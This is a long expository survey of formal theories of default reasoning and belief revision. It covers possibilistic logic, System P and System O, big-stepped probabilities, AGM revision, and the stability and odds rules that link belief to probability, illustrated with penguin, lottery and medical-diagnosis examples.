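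The same distribution represents a possibilistic knowledge base containing "if it is a bird, it flies" at degree 0.5 and the two penguin rules at 0.8. Adding the certain fact "Tweety is a penguin" creates a contradiction at degree 0.5, but "Tweety doesn't fly" still follows at degree 0.8.

The least committed distribution also implies that red birds normally fly. None of the defaults mentions colour, so the red and non-red versions of a state get the same degree. System P does not yield this conclusion, because a default follows in System P only if it holds in every distribution that satisfies the three constraints, and some of these distributions make flightless red birds more possible than flying ones.

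### Other meanings for the same rules

Researchers have proposed several other interpretations of defaults that look quite unlike this one. Each validates exactly the inferences of System P.

| Interpretation | A ⇝ B holds when |
|---|---|
| Possibility | Π(A and B) > Π(A and not B) |
| Infinitesimal probability | P(B given A) is infinitely close to 1 |
| Ranking function | A is less surprising with B than without it |
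| Belief function with extreme masses | Bel(B given A) is infinitely close to 1 |
| Big-stepped probability | P(B given A) > ½ |

The interpretation in terms of infinitesimal probability goes back to Ernest Adams, and Pearl later brought it into artificial intelligence. A default follows from others if we can make its conditional probability as close to 1 as we like by making theirs close enough to 1. The And rule is valid under this interpretation because the uncertainty of its conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its two premises, and this sum shrinks to 0 as they do.

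Spohn's ranking functions, which grade surprise in whole numbers from 0 upwards, link possibility theory to infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose the states in the penguin table have ranks 0, 1 and 2 instead of degrees 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and a state of rank k has a probability proportional to εᵏ. With ε = 0.01, the three defaults all have conditional probabilities of about 0.98, which approach 1 as ε shrinks. The sum of finitely many numbers of such different sizes is roughly the largest of them, so addition behaves like taking a maximum.

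The same thing happens with belief functions. Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets (2013), in *Belief functions and default reasoning*, a paper from 1995, allow only masses that are infinitely close to 0 or to 1. When an agent learns A, her belief in B becomes

1 − Pl(A and not B)/Pl(A),

so it is close to 1 when "A and not B" is infinitely less plausible than A. The plausibility of a proposition is at least that of its most plausible state and at most the sum over all its states. With finitely many states, these two limits have the same order of magnitude, so plausibility also behaves like a maximum.

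For the penguin rules, the least committed belief function puts a mass of 1 − ε on the set of states that break no rule, ε − ε′ on the set of states that break neither penguin rule, and ε′ on the set of all states, where ε′ is infinitely smaller than ε. These focal sets are nested. Each state has a plausibility of 1, ε or ε′, which gives the same three groups as before.

Big-stepped probabilities avoid infinitesimals. Paul Snow proposed them for this purpose, and *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, 1999) proved that they give exactly System P. In any set A, the most probable state is more probable than all the others in A combined. P(B given A) is therefore above ½ exactly when the most probable state in A belongs to B. If that state belongs to both B and C, it belongs to "B and C", so the And rule holds.

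We can build such a probability for the penguins by giving each of the eight states a weight. A flying bird that isn't a penguin gets 128, and the two kinds of animal that are neither birds nor penguins get 64 and 32. A flightless bird that isn't a penguin gets 16, a flightless penguin that is a bird gets 8, and a flying penguin that is a bird gets 4. Penguins that aren't birds get 2 if they are flightless and 1 if they fly. A bird then flies with probability 132/156, or about 0.85. A penguin is a bird with probability 0.8 and flightless with probability 0.67, so a default doesn't need a probability near 1.

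*A Logic with Big-Stepped Probabilities That Can Model Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Doder, 2011) gives complete axioms for these probabilities. Its formulas can express that P(A) is at least a given number or that one sentence is at least as probable as another. Two of the inference rules need infinitely many premises, for the same reason that the completeness theorem for belief functions covered only finite sets of premises.

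### Why the interpretations agree

Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, argue that such different interpretations almost inevitably produce identical conclusions, a result Pearl called remarkable. They define a plausibility measure Pl (unrelated to the plausibility of Dempster-Shafer theory) as any assignment of values to propositions in which a proposition never gets a lower value than one that entails it. The values needn't be numbers, and some may not be comparable with each other. A ⇝ B holds if Pl(A and B) > Pl(A and not B), or if A has the lowest value, the one given to the impossible proposition.

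All the interpretations in the table fit this definition, and so does the original one by Kraus and colleagues, in which "birds normally fly" is true when the most normal birds fly. Friedman and Halpern prove that the rules of System P are valid for a plausibility measure exactly when it meets two conditions:

- For incompatible propositions A, B and C, if "A or B" is more plausible than C, and "A or C" is more plausible than B, then A is more plausible than "B or C".
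- If two propositions both have the lowest value, so does their disjunction.

The condition on A, B and C restates the And rule. When one of the three is true, its premises mean we accept "not C" and "not B", and its conclusion means we accept both together. Ordinary probabilities can violate it. If A has probability 0.2 and B and C have 0.4 each, both premises hold, since "A or B" and "A or C" each have probability 0.6, which is more than 0.4. The conclusion fails because A's probability of 0.2 is less than the 0.8 for "B or C".

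That explains why every interpretation validates System P. To explain why none validates more, Friedman and Halpern use a condition they call richness. A class of measures is rich if, for any list of mutually exclusive sentences, some measure in the class ranks them in strictly decreasing order, with the last one impossible. If all the measures in a class validate System P, the class validates no further inferences from finite sets of defaults if and only if it is rich. This is a very weak requirement, because a class that fails it must rule out some order of plausibility before any defaults are stated.

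### Going beyond System P

Concluding that red birds fly therefore requires selecting one or a few of the measures that satisfy the defaults, instead of considering them all. The least committed possibility distribution is one such selection, and it gives the same conclusions as Pearl's System Z and Lehmann and Magidor's "rational closure". Any single possibility ranking also obeys a rule called rational monotony. For example, if birds normally fly, and it isn't the case that birds are normally not red, then red birds normally fly, because all the most possible birds fly and some of them are red.

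Even the least committed distribution misses some conclusions we would expect. Suppose we add the default that birds normally have legs. A flightless penguin has degree 0.5 whether or not it has legs, because it already breaks the rule that birds fly. We therefore cannot conclude that penguins have legs, a problem known in possibilistic logic as the drowning effect.

Benferhat and colleagues solve the problem with belief functions, treating each default as a separate piece of evidence and combining them with Dempster's rule. Each default has its own ε, and puts a mass of 1 − ε on the states that don't break it and ε on the set of all states. The plausibility of a state is then proportional to the product of the εs of the rules it breaks. A flightless penguin with legs breaks one rule and a flightless penguin without legs breaks two, so the one with legs is infinitely more plausible. For the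 penguin defaults to hold, the ε for "birds fly" must be infinitely larger than the other two, so the more specific rules again take priority.

This method also correctly leaves some conflicts between defaults unresolved. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both. The two defaults don't determine which has the smaller ε, so we can't conclude whether Nixon was a pacifist.

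### From accepted beliefs to possibility rankings

A default A ⇝ B can also mean that an agent accepts B when all she knows is A. In *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance*, Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2004) start from this idea and ask what her judgements of relative likelihood must look like. She may leave some propositions uncompared. In a context C, she accepts A if she judges "A and C" more likely than "not-A and C". The main requirement is that the propositions she accepts in any context are closed under entailment and conjunction. She must also judge the impossible proposition less likely than every other proposition.

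Suppose a physician considers flu more likely than a cold and more likely than an allergy. Then "flu or allergy" is more likely than a cold, so she accepts that it isn't a cold. In the same way, she accepts that it isn't an allergy. By closure she accepts that it is flu, so she must consider flu more likely than "cold or allergy". Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 violate this requirement, because flu is more likely than either alternative but less likely than the two together.

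Dubois and colleagues prove that for any such agent there is a family of possibility rankings such that she accepts A in a context exactly when every ranking in the family makes A more possible than not-A there. For example, suppose the physician's only judgement is that "flu or cold" is more likely than an allergy. Of the six ways to rank the three illnesses without ties, the four that don't put allergy on top fit her judgement. All four make "flu or cold" more possible than its negation, so she accepts it. If she then learns that it isn't a cold, she accepts neither flu nor allergy, because three of the rankings put flu above allergy but the fourth, "cold, allergy, flu", puts allergy above flu.

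The theorem supports the view that possibility theory is the natural numerical counterpart of outright belief, but the result depends on requiring closure in every context. Suppose flu has a probability of 0.7 and three other illnesses have 0.1 each. With a threshold of one half, the physician's present beliefs are closed, because flu is more probable than the other three combined. If she learns that it isn't flu, each of the other three has a probability of ⅓. She would then believe, for each one, that it isn't the cause, while knowing that one of them is. Dubois and colleagues' theory therefore rules out these probabilities, while a theory that requires closure only for present beliefs allows them.

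### Rules at an ordinary threshold

Suppose that A ⇝ B means that P(B given A) is at least 0.9. Three rules of System P then fail, including And and cautious monotony. Out of 100 robins, let 80 sing and fly, 10 only sing, and 10 only fly. The defaults "robins sing" and "robins fly" both hold, since 90 robins sing and 90 fly. The And rule fails because only 80 do both. Cautious monotony fails because only 80 of the 90 that sing also fly, which is about 89 per cent.

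The Or rule can fail when the two conditions overlap. Suppose 90 patients have both a cough and a headache, 10 have only a cough and 10 have only a headache. All of the 90 with both symptoms have flu, and none of the others do. Flu then occurs in 90 per cent of patients with a cough and 90 per cent of patients with a headache, but in only 90 out of 110, or 82 per cent, of patients with at least one of the symptoms.

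James Hawthorne collected rules that do survive at every threshold, in a set now known as System O. Hawthorne and Makinson (2007), in *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference*, examine where such rules part company with those of qualitative reasoning. System O keeps reflexivity, left logical equivalence and right weakening, and replaces the other three rules with weaker ones:

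- Very cautious monotony: A ⇝ (B and C) gives (A and B) ⇝ C.
- Exclusive Or: A ⇝ C and B ⇝ C give (A or B) ⇝ C, provided that A and B cannot both be true.
- Weak And: A ⇝ B and (A and not C) ⇝ C give A ⇝ (B and C).

Very cautious monotony holds because the probability of C given "A and B" equals the probability of "B and C" given A divided by the probability of B given A. The divisor is at most 1, so the result is at least as high as the probability of "B and C" given A. Exclusive Or holds because, when A and B are mutually exclusive, the probability of C given "A or B" is a weighted average of its probabilities given A and given B. The strange-looking premise of weak And can be true only if "A and not C" has probability 0. C is then certain given A, so "B and C" is as probable given A as B alone.

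Adding the full And rule to System O gives System P, so reasoning with thresholds and reasoning about what is normal differ by a single rule. Cautious monotony, for example, follows in two steps. The And rule turns A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C into A ⇝ (B and C), and very cautious monotony turns that into (A and B) ⇝ C.

Makinson shows that And, Or, Cut and cautious monotony all obey the limit Kyburg relied on, that a conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. In the examples above, this limit guarantees a probability of at least 0.8 for the conclusion, and the actual values were 0.8, 0.82 and 0.89. Adding an arbitrary condition to a rule has no such limit, since 99 per cent of birds might fly while no penguins do.

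#### No finite list is enough

Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that System O yields every valid rule of this kind that has finitely many premises. Paris and Simmonds disproved this in *O Is Not Enough* (2009). One of the simplest rules that System O does not yield concerns three conditions A, B and C, no two of which can both be true. If D normally follows from "A or B", from "A or C" and from "B or C", then D normally follows from "A or B or C".

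The rule is valid at any threshold t. Each premise means that D is true in at least a share t of the cases covered by one pair. Adding up the three pairs counts every case exactly twice, so D is also true in at least a share t of all the cases. Exclusive Or does not give this conclusion because the pairs overlap. Makinson proves that the rule cannot be derived in System O by constructing a relation over six states that obeys all of that system's rules but not this one.

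Paris and Simmonds prove that no finite set of such rules is enough, and they specify an infinite set that is. Comparative probability had the same problem for a similar reason.

### Big-stepped probabilities and the lottery

Big-stepped probabilities satisfy all of System P at a threshold of one half, so an agent who has them never faces the lottery paradox, in which she believes that each ticket will lose. But they exclude fair lotteries. Dubois and colleagues prove that if a probability ordering over more than two states gives closed beliefs in every context, then it has no ties, except perhaps between the two least probable states. One big-stepped probability over five states is 0.6, 0.3, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

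For example, if the probabilities are 0.4 for flu, 0.4 for a cold and 0.2 for an allergy, "not a cold" and "not an allergy" are both more probable than their negations, so the physician would have to accept flu. By the same argument, she would also have to accept a cold.

Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, use a looser definition, in which each state must be more probable than all the strictly less probable states combined. A fair lottery then counts as big-stepped, because no ticket is less probable than another, though they concede that this use of the name is debatable. Closure still fails under this definition, because each ticket's probability of losing is far above one half.

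Dubois and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that nothing is typical in a fair lottery, so nobody could have sensible defaults about it. Defaults suit a world with regularities, in which planes usually don't crash and houses usually don't collapse. I find this only half convincing. If millions of planes take off every year and a few crash, a list of all the flights looks very much like a list of lottery tickets. We can say that a plane normally lands safely because we are thinking about one flight, with two possible outcomes. But as we saw with stability, thinking about one ticket in the same way also allows the belief that it will lose. So the default about planes depends on how we divide the states at least as much as on any regularity in the world.

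Dubois and colleagues suggest a way to find a suitable division, which is to make the smallest set of states that is more probable than its complement the first cluster, then repeat the procedure on the remaining states. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, any 51 would do as the first cluster, so the choice is arbitrary. The choice can also be arbitrary in ordinary cases. Suppose that flu comes in three equally probable strains with a total probability of 0.7, and that a cold has probability 0.2 and an allergy 0.1. Any two of these five states have a total probability below one half, and any three exceed it, so the first cluster could be the three strains, or one strain, a cold and an allergy. The probabilities alone are not enough to identify flu as a natural group. Dubois and colleagues accept that the clusters should also be meaningful to the agent, and leave finding them as a research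 problem.

### Do people's inferences obey System P?

Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, in *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, tested this on 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse who had no training in logic. The students read about strangers supposedly picked at random from a phone book and rated how possible various combinations of traits were. For example, they rated how possible it was that Simon A. is a vegetarian who enjoys bullfights, and that he is a vegetarian who doesn't. If a student rated the second combination higher, the researchers counted the student as accepting the default that vegetarians normally don't enjoy bullfights. They had selected the defaults beforehand with the help of 32 other students.

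A rule of System P passed if students who accepted its premises accepted its conclusion significantly more often than not. The rules tested passed, though reflexivity and left logical equivalence still had to be tested. The later journal article, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference*, reports one exception, cut, which failed with one of the two kinds of content used. Cut and cautious monotony also held where the students' judgements violated ordinary monotony, which is where these two rules matter most.

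The results show that System P describes these judgements fairly well, but they are weaker evidence that people don't reason with probabilities. A rule could pass even if a large minority of students violated it. If the ratings tracked probabilities, accepting a default would only mean giving it a conditional probability above 0.5. When two defaults each have a conditional probability above 0.75, the conditional probability of their joint conclusion must be above 0.5, so the And rule cannot fail. The preliminary study selected defaults that people find plausible, and many of these are probably that strong. Defaults that barely hold, such as those in the example with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, would distinguish between the two explanations.

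A later study, *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies*, tested thirteen patterns of inference and again found support for System P, as well as for the kind of inheritance that lets one conclude that penguins have legs. *An Experimental Analysis of Possibilistic Default Reasoning* (Benferhat and Bonnefon, 2004) compared three ways of going beyond System P: the least committed possibility distribution, the belief-function method that uses Dempster's rule, and lexicographic closure, which counts how many rules a state breaks at each level of priority, starting with the highest. People's reasoning resembled only lexicographic closure. With lexicographic closure, as with the belief-function method, one can infer that penguins have legs. But because lexicographic closure counts rules, stating twice that Quakers are normally pacifists and once that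 Republicans normally are not leads to the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist.

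## Do the links hold when new evidence arrives?

Suppose a laboratory test rules out flu. The patient must then have a cold or an allergy, and the frameworks disagree about how confident the physician should be that it is a cold.

| Update rule | Degree for a cold before | Degree after |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian conditioning | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0.6 |
| Possibility theory, product-based | 0 | 0.6 |
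| Possibility theory, min-based | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditioning the whole credal set | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

### Where the numbers come from

Bayesian conditioning removes flu and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. A cold gets 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and an allergy gets about 0.33, which keeps the odds of a cold to an allergy at 2 to 1.

Dempster's rule treats the laboratory result as a mass of 1 on {C, A}. It discards the 0.5 on {F}, which contradicts the result, and moves the 0.3 on {F, C} to {C} and the 0.2 on the full set to {C, A}. Dividing by the remaining total of 0.5 gives {C} a mass of 0.6. This equals the chance that the fever is a reliable sign, because the flu kit must have failed and the fever is the only evidence left.

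In possibility theory, flu gets degree 0, and at least one other degree has to rise to 1. The product-based rule divides the remaining degrees by the largest. A cold goes from 0.5 to 1 and an allergy from 0.2 to 0.4, so the necessity of a cold is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This matches Dempster's rule because both rules divide the plausibility of each remaining state by the plausibility of the evidence. The min-based rule raises only the most possible remaining state to 1 and leaves an allergy at 0.2, so the necessity of a cold is 0.8. This rule needs only the order of the degrees. But if the degrees measure evidence, 0.8 is too high, because it was the support for "flu or cold", and most of that support came from the kit, which has turned out to be faulty.

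The last row conditions every probability function in the credal set, except those that are certain of flu. If the 0.3 on {F, C} goes entirely to flu and the 0.2 on the full set goes to an allergy, a cold ends up with probability 0. If both go to a cold, it ends up with probability 1. The interval therefore widens even though the physician has learned something.

The rules differ in how far the laboratory result counts against the fever as evidence. Dempster's rule keeps the odds between "only the fever is reliable" and "both fail" at 0.3 to 0.2, as if the result were equally likely in both cases. The physician's probabilities assign only 0.1 of the 0.3 to patients without flu, but all of the 0.2. This makes a patient without flu more likely if the fever is unreliable, so the odds change to 0.1 to 0.2. The credal set allows every division of the masses. This is right if the masses come from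 the clinic's incomplete records, because the share of colds among the patients without flu could be anything.

The result also depends on whether the physician converts or conditions first. If she converts her masses to Smets's betting probabilities and then conditions, the probability of a cold is 0.217/0.283, or about 0.76. If she conditions by Dempster's rule and then converts, it is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

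### AGM revision

A physician who believes outright that the patient has flu cannot add "not flu" to her beliefs without contradicting herself. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, distinguishes such addition, called expansion, from revision, which first withdraws enough beliefs to make the rest consistent with the evidence. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard axioms for revision, known by their initials as AGM.

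According to the axioms, the agent believes the evidence, and her new beliefs are closed under entailment and conjunction. They are also consistent, unless the evidence itself is contradictory, and equivalent pieces of evidence have the same effect. Two further axioms govern how much changes:

- Inclusion: every new belief follows from the old beliefs together with the evidence.
- Preservation: if the evidence is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.

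So if the evidence E is compatible with her strongest belief B, her new strongest belief is "B and E". The last two axioms require the same when evidence she has already accepted becomes more specific.

A revision method obeys the axioms if and only if it comes from a ranking of states that allows ties. The agent's strongest belief is the set of top-ranked states, and after the agent learns E, it becomes the set of top-ranked states in E. In *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting* (2025), Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues credit this form of the theorem to Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, who simplified an earlier construction by Adam Grove.

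A possibility distribution is such a ranking. The physician ranks flu above a cold and a cold above an allergy, so she believes the patient has flu. If she learns that it is not flu, she believes it is a cold. Gärdenfors described the same process using "entrenchment", an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Boutilier interprets the necessity of a sentence as its degree of entrenchment, and Dubois and Prade showed that necessity measures are the numerical measures that fit such orderings. For the physician, "flu or cold" has necessity 0.8, while "flu" and "flu or allergy" have only 0.5. When she has to give up "flu", she keeps "flu or cold" and concludes that it is a cold.

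The two conditioning rules for possibility differ in how well they fit AGM. If she believes whatever has positive necessity, both obey the axioms, because both preserve the order of the remaining states. Suppose instead that her threshold for belief is a necessity of 0.7, so that her strongest belief is "flu or cold". If she then learns "not flu", which is compatible with that belief, Preservation requires her to keep it and so believe she is dealing with a cold. The min-based rule gives "cold" a necessity of 0.8, so she believes it. The product-based rule gives it 0.6, so she suspends judgement between a cold and an allergy. The min-based rule obeys AGM at every threshold because, among the remaining states, it changes the degrees of only the most possible ones.

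#### Repeated revision

AGM determines the new beliefs but not the new ranking, so it puts no real limits on the next revision. Suppose the physician has accepted "not flu" on good but fallible evidence and believes it is a cold, and a second test then rules out a cold. She must go back to flu or move on to an allergy. Under a method Boutilier proposed in 1996, only the top-ranked states compatible with the evidence move to the top, so the ranking after "not flu" is cold, flu, allergy, and she returns to flu. If all the states compatible with the evidence move above the others, the ranking is cold, allergy, flu, and she concludes that it is an allergy.

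Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four axioms for repeated revision in 1997, and both methods satisfy them. The axioms preserve the order among states in which the evidence is true, and among those in which it is false. They imply that evidence has no lasting effect if later evidence contradicts it. Delgrande and colleagues mention the criticism that an agent who accepts a conjunction of a thousand claims and then finds that one is false would therefore have to revise as though she had never heard the other 999.

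Spohn's ranking functions, which grade disbelief in whole numbers, settle the physician's case by recording how firm each piece of evidence is. If flu has rank 0, a cold 1 and an allergy 3, and she learns "not flu" with firmness n, she subtracts the lower of the other two ranks from both, which puts a cold at 0 and an allergy at 2, and then gives flu rank n. The second most plausible diagnosis, after a cold, is flu if n is 1 but an allergy if n is 3.

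The order of the states alone would not determine the result here. If an allergy had started at rank 2 instead of 3, the order would have been the same, but flu and an allergy would have been tied after she learned "not flu" with firmness 1. A purely ordinal method can avoid numbers only by treating all evidence as equally firm. The product-based rule for possibility is the special case of Spohn's method in which the evidence is certain. If rank k corresponds to possibility 2⁻ᵏ, subtracting ranks is the same as dividing possibilities.

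### The tracking problem

If outright belief meant a probability of 1, Bayesian conditioning could never remove a belief, because it never lowers a probability of 1. Conditioning is also undefined when the evidence has probability 0. Makinson notes that such evidence can still make sense. A random point on the earth's surface has probability 0 of lying exactly on the equator, yet it is natural to say that a point on the equator has probability ½ of being in the western hemisphere. Some theories therefore take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities.

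If belief requires less than certainty, ordinary conditioning can remove beliefs, and the physician can get from old probabilities to new beliefs in two ways. She can read off her beliefs and then revise them, or condition her probabilities and then read off her beliefs. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, say that a revision method tracks conditioning if both ways always produce the same beliefs. The tracking problem is to find such a method that doesn't use the probabilities again at each step.

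The Lockean thesis behaves oddly when new evidence arrives. Suppose flu has probability 0.5, a cold and an allergy have 0.25 each, and the threshold for belief is 0.75. The physician believes that it isn't a cold and that it isn't an allergy. Lin and Kelly close her beliefs under conjunction, so she also believes it is flu. She then learns for certain that it isn't an allergy. The probability of flu rises to 0.67 and that of a cold to 0.33, so the probability of "not a cold" falls below the threshold. She gives up her belief in flu even though she has just confirmed one of its consequences, that it isn't an allergy.

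#### Why no AGM method can track conditioning

Lin and Kelly prove that the problem has no AGM solution when there are at least three states and the rule for reading off beliefs is "sensible". This means that:

- The agent never believes a contradiction.
- For each state, there is a range of probabilities at which she believes it is the actual one.
- There is also a range at which her strongest belief leaves several states open.
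- If she believes that a state is actual, she still does when its probability rises and the others shrink in proportion.

Suppose a rule meets these conditions and tracks conditioning by an AGM method. Once a cold is ruled out, the physician's belief in flu depends only on the odds of flu to an allergy, so there is a critical value, say 3, above which she believes flu. Once flu is ruled out, there is likewise a critical value for the odds of a cold to an allergy, and suppose it is also 3. Now let the odds be 3.02 for flu, 2.99 for a cold and 1 for an allergy. On learning "not a cold" she would believe flu, so by Inclusion her present beliefs must already exclude an allergy. On learning "not flu" she would not believe a cold, so by Preservation her strongest belief cannot be "cold" or "flu or cold", and must be flu.

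She therefore believes flu at a probability of 0.431, although a cold has 0.427. By Preservation she also believes it after learning "flu or cold". The same argument works however close the two probabilities are, and it shows that she believes a cold when a cold is slightly more probable. So when only flu and a cold remain, she can suspend judgement at no more than one exact ratio of their probabilities. Lin and Kelly extend this result to all disjunctions, and the extended result contradicts the requirement that she leave several states open over a range of probabilities.

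#### A rule based on odds

Lin and Kelly's solution ranks one state above another when the first is more than t times as probable as the second, for some fixed t. The agent believes that the actual state is one that no other state outranks. Conditioning never changes the odds between two remaining states, so the new ranking is the old one without the excluded states, and the two routes always agree. With three states there are only 19 possible rankings, so an agent can revise without knowing the exact probabilities. Isaac Levi considered the same rule in 1996 but rejected it because he saw no justification for it in decision theory.

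Suppose t is 5 and the physician has her usual probabilities of 0.7 for flu, 0.2 for a cold and 0.1 for an allergy. Flu is 7 times as probable as an allergy but only 3.5 times as probable as a cold, so she believes "flu or cold". If she learns "not flu", a cold is only twice as probable as an allergy, so she leaves both open. This violates Preservation, as product-based possibility did at a threshold of 0.7, because both compare ratios with a fixed cut-off.

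Lin and Kelly defend the violation with an example about two acquaintances, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows us car keys and a driving licence, so we believe that one of them owns a Ford. If we then learn that Nogot was pretending, we should not conclude that Havit is the owner, because our belief rested almost entirely on the evidence about Nogot.

### Revision under the stability rule

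Leitgeb's stability rule breaks Inclusion instead. It requires each state in the strongest belief to be more probable than all the states outside that belief combined. Suppose flu has probability 0.4, and a cold and an allergy have 0.3 each. No single illness or pair is stable, so the physician believes only what is certain. When she learns "not an allergy", the probability of flu rises to 4/7, or about 0.57, and that of a cold to 0.43. Flu is now more probable than the only alternative, so she believes it. But her old beliefs and the evidence together imply only "flu or cold".

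She would also believe "not a cold" if she learned that it is an allergy. She will therefore believe it whichever way the allergy question turns out, yet she does not believe it now. Her probability for "not a cold" is 0.7 now, higher than the 0.57 at which she would accept it after learning "not an allergy". The rule can be defended, because it depends on whether some possible evidence could overturn the belief. The result is still awkward for anyone who thinks of belief as a sign of high confidence.

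Learning something already believed can produce new beliefs. If flu, cold and allergy have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the strongest stable proposition is "flu or cold", so the physician already believes that it isn't an allergy. If she becomes certain of this, the probability of flu rises to 0.53 and she believes it is flu. No ranking of the states can reproduce this, because removing a state that was not at the top leaves the top states unchanged.

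Preservation does hold. If every state in the strongest belief outweighs all the states outside it combined, removing some states cannot increase the total that each remaining state in the belief has to outweigh.

#### Mierzewski's theorem

Krzysztof Mierzewski, in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, describes exactly which patterns of revision come from the stability rule, without mentioning probabilities. Let σ(E) be the agent's strongest belief after learning E. For stability at one half and finitely many states, all with positive probability, some probability function produces σ if and only if:

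- σ(E) is non-empty whenever E is, and lies inside E.
- If σ(E) overlaps F, then σ(E and F) lies inside "σ(E) and F".
- If, for each Xᵢ in a finite list, learning "A or Xᵢ" makes Xᵢ the strongest belief, then learning "A or any of the Xs" leads the agent to believe that one of the Xs is true.
- A cancellation condition like Dana Scott's holds for the comparisons that σ reveals.

The comparisons come from what the agent would believe on learning new evidence. If she would believe a on learning "a, c or d", then a must be more probable than c and d together; otherwise it is at most as probable. Suppose she would believe a on learning "a, c or d" and b on learning "b, e or f", but would not believe a on learning "a, c or e" or b on learning "b, d or f". The first two dispositions make a and b together more probable than c, d, e and f together, and the other two make them at most as probable.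 No probability function fits all four, and the cancellation condition rules the pattern out. Mierzewski also proves a version for every rational stability threshold.

A ⇝ B now means that the agent would believe B on learning A. Of the rules for defaults, this logic satisfies And, cautious monotony and rational monotony, the last of which fails for ordinary probability thresholds and for Lin and Kelly's rule. It violates Or and Cut. It also violates exclusive Or, which holds at every probability threshold, but it satisfies the rest of System O. Lin and Kelly's rule satisfies all of System P, including Or and Cut, but not rational monotony. Their impossibility theorem suggests that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable, since under its assumptions no tracking method can satisfy both Or and rational monotony.

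Lin and Kelly had warned that a solution should not "peek" at the probabilities, and it is debatable whether Mierzewski's axioms meet this standard. The axioms contain no numbers, but their cancellation condition encodes the addition of probabilities. A ranking of states, which is all that AGM or the odds rule needs, encodes much less. Mierzewski accepts that no sharp test separates qualitative methods from the rest, and suggests measuring the complexity of the formula about probabilities that each rule needs. The Lockean thesis needs a single inequality. Stability needs a formula of the form "there is a proposition such that every part of it ...", but uses only sums of probabilities. Lehrer's rule, in one formulation, also needs products.

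### Which requirement should go?

Preservation looks the weakest of the AGM axioms once belief falls short of certainty. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) gives an example in which somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.99, we believe that this will take at most seven tosses (probability 0.992). The first toss lands tails. That is compatible with our belief, so preservation requires us to keep it. But we should now expect heads within the next seven tosses, which means up to eight in total. To keep the old belief, we would have to think that the tails made heads more likely on the remaining tosses.

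Lin and Kelly's rule handles the coin well, but it has a serious defect, which is that it can lead an agent to believe something improbable. Suppose someone will draw one card from a deck that is ordinary with probability 0.9 and a trick deck of 52 aces of spades with probability 0.1. If the states specify both the deck and the card, each card from the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017, so the trick deck is nearly six times as probable as any of them. With t at 5, the agent therefore believes that the deck is a trick deck, although the probability of that is only 0.1. The problem disappears if the states specify only the deck, but drawing an ace of spades then changes the odds between the two decks without excluding either, and the rule loses some of its guarantees about revision.

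Goodman and Salow's alternative adds answers, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the threshold, so a belief is never improbable. It also keeps the principle that learning something one already believes never removes a belief. But Preservation can fail, as with the coin, and so can Inclusion. If we are told that the coin landed heads within seven tosses, we come to believe that it took at most six. The choice between the two rules depends on whether a belief must always be probable, and allowing outright belief at a probability of 0.1 removes most of the reason for connecting belief to probability.

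Leitgeb prefers to keep AGM and loosen the link between the two kinds of belief. The agent's strongest belief must be stable, but it need not be the strongest stable proposition, so her probabilities no longer determine her beliefs. AGM revision through the nested stable sets always meets this weaker condition, but the Lockean threshold may have to change. Suppose a physician gives flu a probability of 0.7, a cold 0.2 and a third diagnosis 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, she believes the patient has flu. If she learns that it is not flu, AGM requires her to believe it is a cold, which now has probability 0.67, so her threshold must fall. Mierzewski doubts that there is a reason for such a shift unless one already accepts AGM.

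The conflict also depends on treating evidence as certain. Delgrande and colleagues use Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability of the evidence to some value s below 1. Suppose flu, a cold and an allergy start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the evidence is "not an allergy". Any s above 0.7 and up to 0.875 then makes "flu or cold" the physician's strongest belief, as AGM requires. Beyond 0.875 she also believes it is flu. If the starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, no s gives the result AGM requires, because s must be above 0.75 to rule out an allergy and at most 0.75 to keep a cold possible. Inclusion fails in this case, but Preservation can always hold.

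Mierzewski (2018), in *Probabilistic Stability*, shows that raising the stability threshold does not in general restore agreement with AGM, but forgetting the exact probabilities does. An agent who remembers only her outright beliefs and her ranking of states can take the highest-entropy probability function that would produce that ranking under the stability rule, condition it on the new evidence, and read off her new beliefs. The result always obeys AGM. If the physician believes only what is certain, this function gives each illness a probability of ⅓. After she learns "not an allergy", flu and a cold have ½ each, so she believes "flu or cold" and nothing stronger. A physician who still remembers that flu had 0.4 has more information, which leads her to a belief that AGM does not allow.
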